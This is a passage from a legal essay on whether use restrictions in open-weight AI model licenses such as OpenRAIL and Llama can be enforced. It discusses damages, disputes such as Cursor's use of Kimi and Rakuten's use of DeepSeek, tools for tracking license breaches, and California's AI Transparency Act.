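Suppose Ana had instead started from BigScience's BLOOM and passed on the use restrictions, as its OpenRAIL license requires, and Ben had accepted them. Ben would then have a contract with Ana, but she might have no interest in suing him.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examines the sentence that was supposed to deal with this. It requires people who distribute the model to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision by You" in their own agreements. Mitchell asks who is supposed to enforce them. The wording could mean only that Ana must be able to enforce the restrictions against Ben, or that she must put them in the agreement, leaving open who enforces them. It doesn't clearly let either BigScience or the councillor Ben harmed sue him.

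Under another clause, distributors "shall require" their users to comply. Mitchell would have preferred wording that made users agree to comply, since agreement is what creates a contract. He also can't tell whether Ana has to act when Ben breaks the rules, for example by writing to him or suing him.

American law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit that person. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, relies on this idea in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. It bought Vizio televisions and argues that, as a buyer, it can enforce an open-source license requiring the company to share source code, even though it didn't write the code. The license for BLOOM could have explicitly allowed victims to enforce its restrictions. Mitchell suggests such a clause, along with duties to enforce the restrictions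 and report suspected violations. He thinks a clear threat of legal action would deter some people even if nobody sued.

The restrictions are also vague. Ben's messages would count as harassment on almost any reading, but Stable Diffusion's license also forbids using the model to "disparage" others. Read literally, that could cover a cartoon of the councillor asleep in a meeting, or an honest bad review of a restaurant. Courts usually interpret an unclear standard contract against whoever wrote it, so a developer would probably win only the obvious cases. A cautious company might still avoid lawful uses that the license only arguably forbids.

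### What Meta could win

If copyright did protect the weights, Meta might not have to prove any loss. The Copyright Act lets an owner choose statutory damages, a sum the court sets within fixed limits. The maximum is $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Because the limit applies to each work, if ChattyBot infringed only one, Ana would owe no more than $150,000 in statutory damages however many people downloaded it. Meta could get statutory damages only if it had registered the weights before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing them. To register them, it would need to persuade the Copyright Office that a human had written them.

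Contract damages are meant to put Meta where it would have been if Ana had kept her promise. Meta gives Llama away, so she would have paid it nothing. It lost a "Built with Llama" notice and perhaps some goodwill, both hard to price. Under California law, which governs the Llama license, a breach without damage doesn't support a claim, as Alsup noted in *X Corp.*, although a court may sometimes award a token sum. He dismissed X's mention of harm to its reputation as too vague.

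If the councillor sued Meta over the messages, Meta could claim more from Ana, because the Llama license makes users cover claims that arise from their use or distribution of the model. Ana could then owe a large sum, at least in theory.

A court order might be more useful than money. Meta could terminate Ana's license and ask a judge to make her take ChattyBot down, or it could ask for an order that she add the missing license. Courts rarely order someone to perform a contract, but the Conservancy is seeking such an order to make Vizio release source code. An order against Ana wouldn't cover the copy on Ben's computer or any that other people had already downloaded. If Meta did somehow win against Ben, Mitchell's warning about people with few assets would apply. The judgment might be worth little more than a promise to stop, and Meta would still have to pay its lawyers.

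The restrictions most likely to survive preemption are also the ones for which damages are hardest to prove. When someone uses the free version of a model for business, a developer that sells commercial licenses can use the license price to measure its loss. Harassment has no comparable price, and most of the harm falls on the councillor, who isn't a party to the contract.

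## Broken licenses without lawsuits, and the policies that rely on them

No developer is known to have sued anyone like Ana or Ben. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley found that AI companies had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had asked a court for damages or an injunction. Court news up to December 6, 2026 shows no suit to enforce an OpenRAIL, Llama or similar license. The AI lawsuits in the news are mostly about training data, such as the three described in Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. The press could have missed a small case, and companies may have settled disputes before filing anything. But a ruling on whether a use restriction binds anyone would be hard to miss, because lawyers have been waiting for one.

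Users have breached model licenses many times. Stable Diffusion's license forbids harassing people, and users have modified open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley call this a perfect test case, but no developer sued. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of several websites that made such images under California's unfair-competition statute, which applies regardless of the license terms.

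Some of the developers that stay out of court are among the largest companies in the world, so cost doesn't fully explain why they don't sue. A developer that sued and lost would show everyone else that they could ignore its restrictions. Even winning could be awkward for a company that scrapes the web itself. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is why Google has done nothing about the many companies that scrape YouTube against its terms.

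### A leak and two missing credits

In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and accepted a license that banned commercial use. About a week later someone posted the weights as a torrent, which people download from one another rather than from a central server. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects a website from liability for its users' uploads if it removes material when a copyright owner complains. If the uploader objects, the site restores the material unless the owner sues within 10 to 14 business days.

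Hosts removed pages because Meta claimed copyright, and no judge had to decide whether copyright covers weights. The takedown notices did not affect the torrent. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

The two disputes that came to light in March 2026 were about attribution. Nobody in either of them alleged a harmful use.

One involved Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model under the MIT license with one added condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name in its interface. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes this condition from the license of the earlier Kimi K2. Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning Kimi. Within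 hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found the name of the underlying model. A customer then copied the license clause into a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and asked why the company hadn't followed it.

VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion, so its revenue was presumably well over the threshold. The company confirmed that it had started from Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. That wouldn't excuse Cursor, because the clause also covers derivative works.

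But Moonshot got its credit within days and didn't complain. On March 20 it congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor may therefore have had a separate agreement that replaced the public license, in which case it didn't break the license.

Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026, though nothing shows that Cursor was the reason. A company that sells access to models as a service must now sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Companies are more likely to obey this clause than users are to obey a ban on harassment, because there are few such companies, Moonshot can easily find them, and they have a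 business to lose.

The other dispute concerned Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. On March 17, Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, developed as part of a government-backed program, and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten released it under Apache 2.0, with a model card (the description published with a model) that credits "the best from the open-source community" but doesn't name DeepSeek, the Chinese lab (Rakuten, 2026). In less than a day, developers found "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, along with dimensions that matched DeepSeek's V3 model exactly. The technology site KOCPC reported this and said Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT license file and added a file called NOTICE.

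The MIT license requires every copy to carry the copyright notice and the license text. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, an online legal guide, calls Rakuten's deletion of DeepSeek's license file a direct violation. But the deletion alone may not be one, because the MIT license doesn't require a file with a particular name. Rakuten could have complied by putting DeepSeek's notice and the license text in the NOTICE file. And if copyright doesn't cover weights, copying them without the notice isn't infringement.

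Rakuten's obligations also depend on which version of V3 it used. DeepSeek first released V3 with use restrictions, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) note in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, and released a later version under the MIT license. If Rakuten started from the first version, it should have passed on those restrictions too, and Apache 2.0 contains none. There is no report that DeepSeek objected or sued.

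### Services that can close an account

A company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a customer, but it can't take back the answers the model has already given. In early 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Trump administration claimed that DeepSeek had trained its AI on stolen data. The output of DeepSeek's R1 model resembled that of OpenAI's o1. Henderson and Lemley report that Melissa Holyoak, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on OpenAI's output in violation of OpenAI's policies.

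A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic made a similar accusation, saying that three Chinese labs had broken its terms in 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It responded by improving its detection and sharing what it had found. In July the dispute reached the White House, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reported, and in September the US government issued an advisory. (Moonshot is the company whose license Cursor's customers were quoting in March.) Court news shows no suit by Anthropic against any of the labs. Such a suit would rest on a ban on training competing models, the restriction that copyright law is most likely to override, and Anthropic would then have to collect its damages in China.

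Anthropic has fought the Pentagon in court in a dispute that began with its use restrictions. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Both cases were about what the government may do to a supplier whose terms it dislikes, so neither court had to decide what a customer owes if it accepts such terms and then breaks them.

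### Nobody is counting the breaches

The Kimi and Rakuten disputes surfaced quickly because each product contained the name of the model it came from. Using a model to harass or deceive people leaves no such evidence in a file the public can inspect, and nobody knows how often people break the restrictions on these uses.

The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues has the most data on use restrictions, but it measures how many people adopt them. It covers 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1% and open-source licenses for 61.5%. The paper describes this as growing adoption, which is true of the number of models. If the percentages refer to licensed models, as they must for the figures to add up, about 79,000 models had RAIL licenses, compared with 41,700 in January 2024. But their share had fallen by half, from 24.0%. (The two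 counts may not sort licenses in quite the same way.)

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could build their own license from ten compulsory restrictions and fifteen optional ones. People created 308 licenses between March 2024 and May 2025, not counting obvious tests. The most popular optional restriction, a ban on intentionally deceiving others, appeared in a quarter of the licenses. Bans on activities that risk death or injury were among the least popular, at 13 to 14%. The researchers guess that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

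These choices show what worries developers, but not whether users comply. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Companies already scan software for open-source code, and a similar scan might find a restricted model on a business's computers, but it wouldn't show whether the business was using the model to write fake reviews. McDuff and colleagues suggest hidden fingerprints that identify a model, watermarks in its output, and a public place to report violations. A fingerprint could have exposed Cursor's use of Kimi even if the name had been removed. It wouldn't help with Ben, who runs ChattyBot at home. Someone would need to have saved his messages, and the messages would need to carry a watermark that he hadn't removed.

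Many of the most popular models have no restrictions to break. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found acceptable-use policies for 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

That count leaves out the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up 19.2% of the list. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licenses don't mention it, and most of the models are under Apache 2.0. A person who downloads one has a strong argument that the policy doesn't apply. Chae and colleagues want developers to include their usage policies in the licenses for open-weight models, but warn that developers often can't detect misuse or do anything about it.

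### Governments that count on licenses

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on open-weight models, including on whether they could reduce equity in areas such as health care, criminal justice and housing. Meta replied that it had published guides to responsible use, and that the Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Meta described the policy accurately, but in offering it as an answer, assumed that people would follow it or that Meta could make them.

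The NTIA's report that year described the option of having a government agency review and approve a model's license before the developer released the weights. The NTIA didn't recommend this, and instead proposed that the government monitor the risks of open models. A license review could catch vague terms, such as the ban on disparaging people, but it wouldn't strengthen a developer's claim against someone who ignored the license. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, France's center of expertise on digital regulation, favors open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage".

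California has gone further by writing license terms into a statute. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of large generative AI systems to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, so that people can trace the material's origin. A provider that licenses its system "shall require by contract" that the licensee keep the system capable of including the disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

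Henderson and Lemley call this a best-effort approach that gives people very little incentive to comply, because they expect no one to enforce the license term. Their criticism is right about the contract but less convincing after the provider revokes the license. The statute itself then requires the licensee to stop. If the licensee carries on, the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers can seek an injunction without having to show that anyone owns the weights.

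The bigger weakness is that the act applies only to licensees. Suppose Ana strips the disclosure out of an open image generator and Ben downloads her version from a public site. The provider can revoke Ana's license once it finds out. Ben never accepted a license, so he could argue that he isn't a licensee and that the provider has nothing to revoke.

### Statutes, norms and empty threats

Henderson and Lemley would rather see legislators ban harmful uses directly. Acceptable-use policies already overlap with the law; defamation and sexual images of children, for example, are illegal in many places regardless of the software used. A statute would bind Ben even though he never clicked to accept any terms, and the councillor or a prosecutor could act on it without waiting for Meta. Legislators also answer to voters, whereas companies write their terms alone and sometimes write bad ones. Henderson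 and Lemley give the example of a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis, which could do more harm than good if it became common. They add that companies will probably enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harassment.

But statutes can't replace every use restriction. The First Amendment prevents American legislators from banning some kinds of hate speech and disinformation. A private company may still prohibit people from using its model to produce such speech, and Henderson and Lemley consider this a real advantage of narrow, enforceable terms.

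Licenses can also influence behavior without anyone going to court. Meta's notices in 2023 partly worked because websites would rather remove a file than argue about who owns it. A company with a legal department may avoid a forbidden use because a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel obliged to honor a contract even if the law wouldn't make them.

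But terms can work as norms only if people know what they are. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a website's terms. Machine-learning researchers are probably more attentive. One reportedly quit Google because he believed it had trained a model on output from OpenAI's GPT-4 (he later returned).

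That attentiveness has a drawback, because the people who take a license seriously are often not the ones it was meant to stop. A man who wants to harass a councillor has much less reason than a safety researcher to read the policy or care about it. The acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits users from deliberately removing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. Researchers have said that such terms discourage them from testing whether released models are safe. Henderson and Lemley also report that AI companies have threatened researchers over unwelcome results, claiming that the research amounted to distillation.

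Law professors Newman and Sawicki warn that a contract term can keep deterring people long after the law has made it void. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but employers kept putting them in contracts, and workers still hesitate to leave. Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools, focusing on copyright and legal disputes rather than use restrictions. They propose that legislators void the most one-sided terms and penalize companies that keep using them.

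A penalty like that would make sense for a ban on building competing models, because the public loses something each time the ban scares off a competitor or researcher. It would make much less sense for a ban on harassment. If Ben had read the policy and left the councillor alone because he believed Meta might sue him, it would hardly matter that Meta would have lost the case.
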